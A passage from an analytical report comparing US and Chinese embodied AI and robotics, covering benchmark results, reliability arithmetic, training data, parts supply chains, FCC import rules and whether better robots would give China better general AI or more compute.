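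The platform is not fully independent of the contestants. Dexmal helped found it with the US company Hugging Face and other organisations, according to Spirit AI's *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source* (2026). Dexmal's DM0.5 later came first on a second version of the test. The published videos make favouritism easier to detect, but Dexmal may still know the tasks better than its rivals.

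*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) offers a more independent test. Its team comes from universities in Hong Kong, mainland China, the US and elsewhere, and a non-profit foundation runs the leaderboard without commercial funding. The test has 42 simulated tasks and 18 on real robots, with the same lighting, equipment and starting positions for every model. In July 2026 the best model succeeded in 12.8 percent of attempts on real robots, while human experts succeeded in 100 percent, according to 雷峰网. If the experts were steering the same robots, the hardware was capable of the tasks and the software was the weak point.

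| Model | Test on real robots | Success rate | Likely count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit v1.5 (China) | RoboChallenge, 30 tasks | 50.3% | 151 of 300 |
| DM0.5 (China) | RoboChallenge, second version, 30 tasks | 43.0% | 129 of 300 |
| StarVLA-α | RoboChallenge, 11 tasks on one type of robot | 33.6% | 37 of 110 |
| π0.5 (US) | The same 11 tasks | 12.7% | 14 of 110 |
| Best model in July 2026 | RoboDojo, 18 tasks | 12.8% | 23 of 180 |

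The last column is inferred from the five percentages, which all match what ten attempts per task would produce. The two results on 11 tasks come from *StarVLA-α* (2026), a paper by that model's own developers.

NVIDIA warns on its developer site that success rates measured over few attempts are very uncertain. A robot that succeeds in nine of ten attempts could have a true success rate from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. The RoboDojo result comes from 180 attempts, so its range is narrower, at about 9 to 18 percent.

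The choice of test matters even more, so a success rate means little without the name of the test. DM0.5 scores 99.0 percent on LIBERO, an older simulated test, but it took first place on RoboDojo with an average success rate of only 19.3 percent, apparently on the simulated tasks.

### Where US and Chinese models stand

Many Chinese developers enter these tests. Chen and colleagues list recent models from Galaxea, Alibaba, Robbyant and other Chinese developers. Most of the US models named in reports of the results are ones that anyone can download, such as π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. The reports name no model from Generalist, Skild, Google DeepMind, Figure or Tesla, and give no score for Physical Intelligence's newer π0.7.

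The low scores for π0.5 may also partly reflect how others prepared it. In Robbyant's contest, all the teams had the same model and robots, yet their results depended heavily on the data they added and how they corrected errors. One team found that the robot's arm sagged as it reached forward, and won after compensating for this in software.

International contests attract a wider field, but many have Chinese hosts. AgiBot ran one alongside ICRA, a leading robotics conference, with 526 teams from 27 countries. A team from Russia's Sber came first in the online round and the US team Aether AI came fourth, according to AgiBot's *Global Showdown* (2026). In the final, held on real robots in Vienna, the Chinese phone maker vivo rose from outside the top four to first, and Sber's team dropped to third (AgiBot, 2026). The change in ranking is one reason not to rely on simulated results.

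At the same conference, 48 teams entered a contest on three factory jobs, including scanning and sorting parcels. A Chinese team, deeptouch.ai, was the only one to get full marks on a task using real robots, according to 智东西's *ICRA真机挑战赛唯一满分，一支中国具身新团队浮出水面* (2026).

US companies do better in tests of reasoning. The Chinese evaluator SuperCLUE tested general AI models on planning, predicting physical events and other skills that a robot's "brain" needs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came second, and models from Alibaba and ZTE tied for third, 聯合新聞網 reported. But a model that plans well may not move a robot well. In November 2026, newer versions of Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a test based on jobs such as making milk tea, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

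Chinese models lead among publicly tested robot models, but the best US models may be better. Even 雷峰网's very favourable article about Dexmal ranks π0.7 among the world's best at handling unfamiliar situations. That fits Chan's view that US firms have the best robot foundation models, though more US companies would have to enter the same tests to confirm it.

### Why 99 percent is not enough

Most jobs consist of many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing *n* steps in a row is *pⁿ*. At 99 percent per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

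The table also shows how many mistakes the robot would make in an eight-hour shift if each step took ten seconds.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Mistakes per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 144 |
| 99% | 37% | 29 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 3 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.3 |

At a 99 percent success rate, someone would have to step in about every 17 minutes. Recovering from mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. A robot that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps but corrects nine out of ten of those mistakes does as well as one that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time.

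Results can be worse than the formula predicts. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) includes results for CALVIN, a simulated test with up to five tasks in a row. An older model, RoboFlamingo, completed the first task 96.4 percent of the time in a setting it had trained in. If the tasks were independent, it would have completed all five 83 percent of the time, but it did so only 66 percent of the time. In a setting it had not trained in, it completed the first task 82.4 percent of the time and all five only 23.5 percent of the time. A likely reason is that each task leaves the arm and the objects in slightly unusual positions, which makes the next one harder.

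Mistakes matter less in parcel sorting, because an error with one parcel rarely affects the next. Dexmal's robots reportedly separate a parcel every three seconds with more than 99 percent accuracy. A 1 percent error rate would mean 12 mistakes an hour, but a warehouse may be able to catch and correct them. So robots can be useful in such jobs long before they can cook a meal or tidy a house unaided.

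### The contest for training data

The internet has plenty of text but very few recordings of robot movements, so robot developers must produce most of their own data. Robbyant has collected 160,000 hours of data and Spirit AI uses roughly 1,000 data recorders, according to Reuters' *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026). Robbyant's total is eight times the amount it used for the model it published in January. If each of Spirit AI's recorders produced four usable hours a day, 250 days a year, they would add about a million hours annually.

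Total hours of training data are hard to compare. Dexmal has 50,000 hours of recordings from real robots and 100,000 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view. The video is much cheaper to collect, but it does not record joint movements or forces, so the model has to infer how a robot could do the same thing.

The evidence that more data leads to better robots is encouraging but thin. In its own tests, Spirit AI found that models trained on varied demonstrations, in which operators had a goal but no script, learned new tasks much faster than models trained on the same amount of scripted data. In Robbyant's contest, one team added more than a hundred recordings that did not match the tasks well, and it scored no higher than in the first round. Other teams found it more effective to record the objects and movements their robots struggled with.

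The amount of data needed to make robots reliable depends on how quickly their failure rate falls as data grows. Suppose a model fails 30 percent of the time and its developer wants to reduce that to 1 percent. If every doubling of the data halved the failure rate, five doublings would be enough, or about 30 times as much data. If every doubling cut the failure rate by only a fifth, it would take about 15, or more than 30,000 times as much data. A country that collects data several times faster would gain a large advantage in the first case but a small one in the second. Measuring how quickly failures fall would require testing a series of models on the same real tasks, with the models differing only in the amount of training data.

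Some companies hope to teach robots each new task with far less data. Reuters reported a claim by Generalist, a US start-up, that its model succeeds 60 percent of the time on simple tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. By comparison, the teams in Robbyant's contest started with 647 recordings for three tasks. Generalist's figure is its own, and Reuters does not say how many attempts it is based on. At 60 percent, a robot would complete five such tasks in a row about 8 percent of the time. China's X Square is working on robots that learn from a single video of a person, which is harder in one respect because a human hand and a robot's gripper move differently.

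Investors are paying for much of this work. Reuters put investment in Chinese embodied AI at 93.5 billion yuan (nearly $14 billion) across 322 deals in the first half of 2026. It called this a fivefold increase from a year earlier, which looks too high. The research firm IT Juzi had already counted 23.2 billion yuan in the first five months of 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *China's internet giants intensify efforts to advance embodied AI*. If the two counts cover the same kinds of companies, investment grew at most about fourfold.

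Some of these investors can also offer places to use robots and collect data. The delivery company Meituan has invested in X Square and Galaxea, and the online retailer JD.com has invested in Spirit AI. That could ease the shortage of workplace data that Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe, at least in shops and warehouses.

### How to judge a demonstration

A video of a robot at work can be genuine and still mislead. Five questions help to establish what it proves:

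1. Who controlled the robot? If a person steered it, the video demonstrates the hardware but not the model. Ask about remote help during difficult moments as well, since a company may call a robot autonomous even if an operator sometimes takes over.
2. How much had the developer rehearsed the task? A robot may have trained on exactly the same objects in the same positions. Ask how many demonstrations it needed and how long the preparation took.
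3. Was the place new to the robot? Changes in lighting, furniture or packaging can cause failures that never occur in the laboratory.
4. How many attempts failed? One success on video could be the best of fifty. Look for a success rate, the number of attempts and an unedited recording.
5. How long did the robot work between human interventions? Count every time someone restarted it, moved an object or corrected a mistake.

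Descriptions of the same deployment can differ widely, so it also matters who checked the results. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer write that a team of UBTech humanoids lifted boxes, assembled parts and checked quality at the carmaker Zeekr's factory in March 2025. Mint reported on a trial at a luxury electric-car factory around the same time, probably the same one, where engineers were still training UBTech's robots to sort parts and move containers.

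The scoring at the August 2026 Games gives a clue about how reliable robots are without remote control. A team that steered its robot remotely received half the points of one that let it work alone. Most teams still chose remote control, so they probably expected their robots to do less than half as well on their own, though some also feared that the robot would freeze or damage the kitchen.

Galbot was an exception and won all three contests without remote control. The household contest lasted about 30 minutes, during which a voice told the robot to fetch a parcel from the door and then return to its work. This performance is much stronger evidence than a promotional video, although the company could practise for these kinds of tasks.

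The five questions give quite different results for the record sprint and for Galbot's first automated pharmacy, which opened in September 2024.

| Question | 100-metre sprint | Galbot's first pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled it? | Unclear from news reports | Galbot's model, but reports do not mention whether people help remotely |
| Rehearsed? | Yes, for one fixed task | Yes, the same job every day |
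| New place? | No, a prepared track | No, the same room of under 50 square metres |
| Failures? | At least one fall | No published count found in reports |
| Time between interventions? | The run lasts under 9 seconds | Not reported |

The sprint is good evidence of strong motors, balance and sturdy construction. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) says that the winner of April's half-marathon navigated autonomously, but does not mention how the sprinter found its way. Developers also designed their robots for running. The phone maker Honor, whose robot won the half-marathon, had since lengthened the robot's legs by 10 centimetres, according to 444's *Usain Bolt világcsúcsánál is gyorsabban futotta le a 100 métert* (2026).

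In an earlier heat, the robot that finished in 8.86 seconds hit the padded barrier behind the finish line and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, said the fall raised harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, recover from mistakes and continue working (*A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record*, ETV Bharat, 2026). The sprint is therefore weak evidence that Chinese robots are close to replacing workers.

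The pharmacy is less spectacular but more relevant. Its robot has reportedly worked around the clock for almost two years and handed out more than a million medicines, or about one a minute. Even at 99.9 percent reliability, it would have made about 1,000 mistakes, more than one a day. Records of its mistakes and of how often staff had to step in would show whether the pharmacy saves much labour. Galbot's partners have opened nearly a hundred of these pharmacies, which suggests the system works well enough for them to want more, at least for a narrow job in a room that rarely changes.

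## Which parts each country needs from the other

US robot makers buy most of their motors and magnets abroad, above all from China, and US universities do much of their robotics research with Chinese robots. Chinese makers run their robots on computers and software from the US company Nvidia and buy some of their most precise mechanical parts from Japan and Germany. Either government could try to exploit the other country's reliance on it, so the chances of a Chinese leap depend partly on how quickly each side could find substitutes.

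### Inside a humanoid

The most expensive parts are usually the actuators, which move the joints. An actuator combines a motor with gears or a screw, which convert the motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger movement. In April 2026 MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, published a report on the Chinese industry, also titled *Embodied AI*. It attributes much of China's cost advantage to electric cars, which use similar batteries, cameras and lidar. Several Chinese carmakers now build humanoids partly from their own car parts.

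The cost shares in the table are rough and vary with the design.

| Part | What it does | Share of parts cost | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors and actuators | Move the joints | About half, including gears, screws and magnets | Mostly China |
| Gears and screws | Trade speed for force | Included above | Japan and Germany lead in precision |
| Rare-earth magnets | Make motors small and strong | Small | China, about 90% of world output |
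| Battery | Powers the robot | About 1% | Mostly China |
| Sensors | Detect surroundings, force and touch | Varies widely | China for lidar, Western firms for force sensors |
| Hands | Grip and use tools | High, because each hand has its own motors and sensors | Both countries |
| Onboard computer | Runs the robot's AI model | About a tenth | Nvidia |
| Training chips | Train the model in a data centre | Not part of the robot | Nvidia and other US firms |
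| Simulation software | Lets virtual robots practise | Not part of the robot | Nvidia leads |

The figure for the computer assumes the use of Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which went on sale in China for about 25,000 yuan ($3,500). It also assumes that the parts cost $34,000 in total, the current cost implied by the Bank of America Institute's forecast.

MERICS also reports that China has 63 percent of the key companies that supply humanoid parts, though a count of companies doesn't measure value or quality. MERICS cites a Chinese ranking of competitiveness in motors, gears, screws and sensors that gave Japan an A, China and Europe a B and the US a C. It gave the US an A for computing and for hands.

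### The price of avoiding Chinese parts

In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that parts for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. The ratio of almost three to one is more useful than the dollar amounts, because prices have fallen since. Many of the alternative suppliers are in Japan, South Korea and Europe, so the higher figure is not the price of an all-American robot.

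Wages determine whether a buyer can afford the difference. Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker cited by MERICS, estimates that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, or about $23,000. This assumes that the robot replaces a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and must pay for itself within two years. Industrial humanoids in China cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan.

By the same rule, a robot that replaced a US worker costing $60,000 a year could cost up to $120,000. Optimus with Chinese parts would fit easily within that limit, but non-Chinese parts alone would exceed it. These limits are generous, because UBTech's founder says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. At half the efficiency and the same hours, the US limit would drop to $60,000, which would still cover the Chinese parts but leave only $14,000 for assembly, maintenance and profit.

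### What US companies and universities buy from China

*Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody in the US currently winds the motors for humanoid actuators, so even companies that design their own usually have them made overseas. It adds that batteries, cameras and onboard computers often come from abroad too, though not always from China. Some suppliers outside China also rely on Chinese parts several steps down the chain, so switching from a Chinese supplier to, say, a Taiwanese one may reduce dependence on China less than it seems. Bethel, Christensen and colleagues are mostly university roboticists who want more federal funding for their field, but start-ups also appear to depend on Chinese parts. Their employees have reportedly flown parts from China in their luggage to keep work on prototypes going, according to Digital Trends'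 *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out*.

Universities depend on complete Chinese robots as well. Unitree sells 74 percent of its humanoids to universities, research institutes and individual developers, and only 9 percent to industry, according to figures from Time cited by Bethel and colleagues. At that share, about 4,100 of the humanoids it shipped worldwide in 2025 would have gone to the first group. Its G1 humanoid costs about $13,500. Over six years the company cut the price of its four-legged robots from $45,000 to less than $2,000. Spot, a four-legged robot from the US company Boston Dynamics, went on sale in 2020 for $74,500, though that price is old and the machines differ in ability.

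Researchers need cheap robots because they break them, modify them and use several at once. But cheap robots have also made it easy for US researchers to neglect hardware. Bethel and colleagues write that academics have tended to treat the robot as a commodity for running their software, which separated them from the people who know how to build one. They think US developers could still gain an advantage by designing hardware and software together, since Chinese suppliers generally do not design their cheap parts around a particular robot's software.

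### What Chinese companies buy abroad

Most major Chinese robot makers use Nvidia products. MERICS reports that UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive Nvidia's Jetson Thor robot computer. Nvidia also supplies Isaac, a set of programs for simulating robots. Unitree uses it to train its robots to make complex movements, and Galbot used it to create a large collection of simulated hand grasps.

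US export controls have focused on chips for data centres. A Jetson module has relatively little memory bandwidth and cannot be linked to other chips, so it is poorly suited to training large models. MERICS warns that Washington could extend its controls to these modules as they become more powerful.

China's main mechanical weakness is precision. The German company Schaeffler and the Japanese companies THK and NSK supply 90 percent of the ball screws used for precise positioning in robots, according to a Chinese investment fund that MERICS cites. China is replacing foreign hardware quickly, and MERICS expects Chinese companies to work on high-end parts next. But as long as Japan and Germany dominate the market for these screws, the US cannot block China's supply without their help.

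### China's plans, money and export licences

Robotics has been a priority for Beijing since at least 2015, when the industrial plan Made in China 2025 named it one of ten key sectors. A roadmap for the plan set a target for Chinese makers to supply 70 percent of industrial robots sold in China by 2025. They reached only 55 percent, so a Chinese target is not a reliable forecast.

Later plans focused more on humanoids. In 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called for mass production by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027. The first goal was arguably met, with thousands of robots shipped, but dependence on Nvidia and on foreign screws makes the second doubtful. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 lists embodied AI among its top new industries. According to MERICS, two related programmes, Robot+ and AI + Manufacturing, aim to build trial production lines for humanoids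 and to double robot density in manufacturing by 2030. If the baseline is the corrected 2024 figure of 166, doubling it would bring China to 332, slightly above the current US level.

China's public funding is smaller than headlines make it seem. The national venture fund and its three regional funds are meant to invest 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, an average of 50 billion a year, across several technologies. By Reuters' count, investors put almost twice that annual average into Chinese embodied AI in the first half of 2026. Local support may matter more to a young company, because some provinces and cities pay up to 30 percent of the cost of automation projects or subsidise purchases of humanoids.

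The state also helps with data, through large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei that coordinate recordings for start-ups. But recordings from one robot are hard to use on another, because companies' hardware and software differ. The ministry's new committee on humanoid standards could make this easier, which would let the many small Chinese makers pool data that none of them could afford to collect alone.

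China's export licences for magnets are its most direct means of pressure. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the US, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements and magnets that contain them. Some of these elements help magnets withstand the heat inside a motor under heavy load. That month, Elon Musk said that the rules had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot, and that China wanted assurances that the company would not use the magnets for military purposes. Licensing lets Beijing delay or refuse individual buyers without announcing a general ban.

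### US import rules and industrial policy

The strictest US measure came on 28 July, when the communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses a national security risk. New models cannot get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before companies can import or sell them in the US. Companies can still import and sell models the FCC had already authorised, and the rule does not affect purchases by the federal government, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). An FCC waiver also allows certain software updates for existing models until at least January 2029.

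The measure applies to robots from every foreign country, although news reports, including The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks*, describe it as a ban on new Chinese robots. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, it covers mobile robots heavier than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) that have sensors, a network connection and navigation software. Fixed factory arms are exempt, and a separate entry covers drones.

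The definition of "foreign-produced" also covers robots from many US companies. To count as domestic, a robot must be made in the US, and US parts must account for more than 65 percent of the cost of its components, rising to 75 percent in 2029. Actuators make up about half of that cost in a typical humanoid, so foreign actuators alone would disqualify it. Ownership does not matter, which appears to settle how the rule treats US-based companies with foreign owners, a question that Bethel and colleagues call unresolved. Boston Dynamics, which belongs to South Korea's Hyundai, would have to pass the same test as Tesla.

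Companies that fail the test can ask the Pentagon for an exemption. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists seven companies whose robots had been approved by late October. Four are based in the US and none in China. The products include a floor cleaner and several warehouse vehicles, but apparently no humanoid from a leading maker. On 30 October, the FCC announced nine more exemptions for robots, drones and power inverters. Companies can lose these exemptions if they do not follow their plans to move production to the US, according to National Law Review's *FCC Exempts Drones, Robots and Inverters*. The rule therefore mainly pushes companies to invest in US factories, rather than banning robots outright.

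The effect on universities is less clear. Digital Trends reports that robots imported purely for research and development remain exempt for now. Bethel and colleagues write that academic research is not among the listed conditions and that universities have no clear way to obtain new models. Both could be right if the exemption covers companies that test products but not ordinary academic research. Laboratories can still buy models authorised before the rule, including units not yet made, so the restriction will affect them more as Unitree replaces its current range.

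On 28 October President Trump signed a White House proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), which declares these imports a threat to national security but does not yet impose tariffs on them. Unlike the FCC rule, it covers factory machinery and parts. For now it only starts negotiations with trading partners. According to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026), officials must report on the negotiations by about 26 April 2027, after which Trump could impose tariffs or quotas, or subsidise US production. The caution makes sense. The Commerce Department found that the US imports most types of robots and industrial machinery, so a tariff would raise the price of the machines that US companies need to build their own.

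Tariffs like those on foreign drones could come next. Trump signed *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) after a similar investigation, and the New York Times reported drone tariffs of up to 100 percent.

The US has no counterpart to China's robotics plans. Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) lists separate measures, such as Pentagon loans to manufacturers and tariff relief for certain industrial robots. Members of both parties have introduced a bill to create a National Robotics Commission. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, already has a commission with a similar name, due to report in March 2027. Because that commission is private, its recommendations will not bind the government.

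### How long substitution would take

The times below are rough estimates of how long a country would need to get usable substitutes in reasonable quantities if its government treated the shortage as urgent. The substitutes may be worse or more expensive than the originals.

| Part | Who needs a substitute | Rough time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | US | 6 to 12 months | Skydio's experience after Chinese sanctions |
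| Motors and actuators | US | 1 to 3 years from allies, 5 to 10 from US factories | No US winding of humanoid motors today |
| Magnets | US | 3 to 5 years | New US plant due to start up in 2028 |
| Cheap research robots | US | 3 to 6 years | Unitree's price cuts took six years |
| Onboard computers | China | 1 to 2 years | Chinese carmakers already design suitable chips |
| Simulation software | China | Up to 1 year | Open-source alternatives exist |
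| Precision screws | China | 3 to 5 years | Slow replacement of foreign industrial robots |

In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, a US drone maker, and cut off its battery supply. Skydio had to ration batteries and did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. Batteries are among the easier parts to replace because several countries make them.

Magnets take longer because a new supplier needs mines and refineries as well as a factory. In July 2025, three months after China introduced its licences, the US miner MP Materials announced an agreement with the Pentagon to build a large magnet plant, which was due to start up in 2028. Japan could supply some magnets before then, but Japanese makers also need rare earths from China.

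US-made actuators will take the longest of the items on the list. The US government has been trying to build up domestic drone production since 2020 and still hasn't finished, even though drones have far fewer motors than humanoids. Bethel and colleagues expect US robots to depend partly on foreign suppliers for a decade or more. They suggest that researchers measure how much gear play or unevenness in motor force a robot's software can tolerate. If it can tolerate more than current specifications allow, more US factories could supply the parts.

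China has closer substitutes for Nvidia's products. The carmaker XPeng runs its Iron humanoid on chips of its own design. Robot models are also small compared with leading language models, so some may not need the most powerful onboard chip, though robots with slower chips would take longer to react. Switching chips still takes months of engineering work because developers have to adapt and retest their software. Nvidia's simulation software is easier to replace, since much of its robot-training code is open-source and existing copies would keep working.

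### Could either side stop the other?

A sudden leap, as defined earlier, happens within about a year. Most of the substitutions above take longer, which supports the argument that either country could halt the other's leap by withholding parts. The opposing argument is that a cut-off pushes the other country to develop substitutes, which ends the dependence that made the cut-off effective.

China's export licences for magnets disrupted US production within weeks, but they also helped bring about a US magnet plant. If the plant opens on time, China will have had about three years of strong leverage, which will then gradually decline. That is long enough to delay a US rival during a Chinese leap in robotics, but not to keep it out of the field permanently.

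The US has less leverage over robots. Washington could stop sales of Nvidia's Jetson modules to China, but they are small and easy to smuggle, and Chinese companies could switch to other chips within a year or two. A ban would cost Nvidia little at first. Even if all 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 had contained a Jetson Thor, sales would have been only about $130 million. The larger loss would come later, because a ban would give developers who now build on Nvidia's software a strong reason to move to a Chinese alternative. Controls on the chips used to train AI in data centres, where the US has a large advantage, would probably hurt Chinese robot developers more than a ban on Jetson modules.

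The FCC rule gives the US little leverage over China either. Most humanoids go to Chinese buyers, and Chinese makers also sell to many countries besides the US, so losing US customers for new models would barely slow them down. The rule could slow US researchers if the restrictions take effect before affordable domestic robots are on sale, so Bethel and colleagues recommend tightening the rules only as alternatives become available.

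The effect of a cut-off also depends on how many robots a country wants to build. A laboratory that needs ten robots to develop a better model can find magnets, screws or chips for them somewhere, but a company that wants to build a million robots can't find enough. Withholding parts therefore does little to prevent a breakthrough in robot software, but it can slow production considerably afterwards. This favours China, because a Chinese company that made the breakthrough could get most of the hardware from domestic suppliers and would mainly need to replace the onboard computer. A US company with the same breakthrough would need millions of motors and magnets, and the Chinese government could decide how quickly it got them.

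## Whether better robots would give China better AI

China could build the world's best robots and still trail the US in general AI. A lead in robotics would threaten the US lead in AI only if something connected the two, and there are three main possibilities. Data from robots might improve general AI models. Robots might help China build data centres and chip factories faster, which would give it more compute. Or robots might make goods and weapons so cheap that the gap in AI models mattered less. Progress in AI also helps robotics, because better AI makes robots easier to build and program.

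### The view that intelligence needs a body

Many leading Chinese researchers think that AI must act in the physical world to become truly general. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a guest post for ChinaTalk, quotes a typical version of this view from Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese lab Z.ai. In Zhang's account, developers first build a "brain" that handles language and images and can predict what will happen in the world, then give it hands and feet. The results of the robot's actions become a training signal that improves the model, and the cycle repeats.

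Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, wants this loop because he thinks a model needs new experience to surpass people, since stored data, however plentiful, contains only what they have already expressed. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, places physical interaction in the last stage of the path to AGI.

Official plans partly reflect these ideas. The five-year plan published in March 2026 encourages work on embodied AI, among other fields, in the same sentence that calls for exploring paths to AGI. In April 2025 China's Politburo heard from Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must cope with physical surroundings and other people, not just handle data. But Qian thinks the state mainly wants robots for economic reasons, such as a shrinking workforce. Marina Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, notes that the premier's 2026 report to parliament lists embodied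 AI as a priority future industry.

Chinese researchers also disagree. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao considers embodied AI crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation. Qian suspects that China's shortage of compute makes the theory attractive, since it turns the country's factories into an advantage and gives Chinese chips time to improve. She adds that US labs, which have plenty of chips, have an equally convenient theory in which AI improves itself by writing software. Either theory could be right despite being convenient.

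The best objection to Wu's argument is that a model can gain new experience without a body. Labs already train models on whether a program runs or a proof checker accepts a proof, and they can run thousands of these attempts at once, which is much faster than practice on real robots. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Physical experience may still be essential for some abilities, but evidently not for mathematics or programming.

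### Whether robot data improves other abilities

Robot developers have very little data by the standards of general AI. Robbyant has collected 160,000 hours in total, and people upload that much video to YouTube in about six hours, at the rate of 500 hours a minute that Google has published. Text is harder to compare. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If Robbyant's robots recorded 14 joint positions 30 times a second, its 160,000 hours would contain about 240 billion numbers, or one for every 60 of DeepSeek's tokens. Most of those numbers would barely differ from the previous readings. The calculation leaves out camera images, but ordinary video can supply images too.

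China does not clearly lead in this kind of data either. The US start-up Generalist said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects.

More robots could raise the totals quickly. If the 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 all recorded for 16 hours a day, they would produce about 220 million hours a year, not far short of YouTube's 263 million. But a robot that does the same job in the same room adds little new information after a while, so the data would be less valuable than the number of hours suggests.

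a16z's *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, an essay by the US venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the same feedback-loop argument as Schmidt and Xu. The firm invests in technology start-ups and wants lighter regulation. Its claim that China overtook the US in robot density in 2021 also relies on the figures that the IFR has since corrected. Neither essay explains why data from robots would make a model better at anything else.

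That is the weakest step in the data route, but training on one kind of data can improve a model at another. In 2024, researchers at the Canadian company Cohere found that adding computer code to a model's training data improved results on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8 percent. Robot data might similarly improve reasoning about space, cause and effect.

Experiments so far give little reason to expect robot data to improve AI more broadly. In 2023, Google researchers trained a series of models called PaLM-E on text, images and robot data together. Knowledge from text and images made the robots better at their tasks, but the models got worse at language. The damage was much smaller in the largest model, which lost 4 percent of its performance at generating text compared with the language model it was built from, while the smallest lost 87 percent.

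Physical Intelligence encountered a related problem in 2025 when it attached an untrained action expert to a vision-language model and trained them together. The training tended to damage the vision-language model's existing knowledge, so the company stopped the action expert's errors from changing the rest of the network. Developers would have no reason to shield a model from robot training if that training improved general knowledge at this scale.

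These results don't rule out a benefit with much more data. A proper test would involve training two large models with the same compute, but with robot data in place of some of one model's text, and comparing them at mathematics, programming and planning. No lab appears to have published such a test at the scale of a frontier model.

Even a positive result would not give China a lasting advantage, because US labs could pay for the same kind of data. Suppose an hour of teleoperation costs $100, including the operator and the robot. Ten million hours would cost $1 billion, or about 0.15 percent of the $650 billion that four US technology companies planned to spend in 2026. Hiring operators and buying robots, many of them with Chinese parts, might take a year or two. That head start could benefit China, but only if its labs had enough compute to train large models on the data.

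### Whether robots can build more compute

Robots could help China build power plants, data centres and chip factories faster. This could threaten the US lead only if a shortage of labour were limiting China's compute, and for the most part it isn't.

Labour does limit some of the work, such as pouring concrete, laying cables and installing cooling equipment, and robots that did these jobs well could shorten construction. But China already adds far more electricity generation each year than the US. The cost savings would also be modest. If on-site labour makes up 10 percent of the cost of an AI data centre, with most of the rest going on chips and other equipment, robots that did all the labour for free would let China build 11 percent more data centres for the same money. By comparison, the top US labs have an estimated 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals.

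The main shortage is of advanced chips. Making them depends on lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, but only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the US has prevented China from buying them. China's best chipmakers therefore use immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which shine light through water. These can print patterns for 28-nanometre-class chips in one exposure, and for the more advanced 7-nanometre class by exposing the same layer of the chip repeatedly. An industry expert told The Insider (*Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США*) that making 5- to 7-nanometre chips this way takes many more steps than with EUV and costs several times as much.

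China began producing its own immersion DUV chipmaking machines in 2026. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, leads the work and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). The Dutch company ASML plans to make about 130 in 2026 and 30 percent more in 2027, so Aishengna's output would be about 12 percent of ASML's in 2027. The Chinese machines need more testing and remain far from matching ASML's. Chinese chipmakers still rely on ASML, which made about 16 percent of its net sales in China in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

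Parts are holding back production. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* reported that some critical parts still come from Japan and that delays at Chinese suppliers have limited output in 2026. More workers or robots on the assembly line would not solve either problem.

The new machines nevertheless arrived sooner than some analysts expected. In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, predicted that China would not reach commercial scale in immersion DUV until the mid-2030s. A month later, *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, contrasted this forecast with news that the first machines would ship within the year. Five machines are not commercial scale, so the forecast could still prove right, but it will look much too pessimistic if 20 machines work reliably in ordinary production by the end of 2027.

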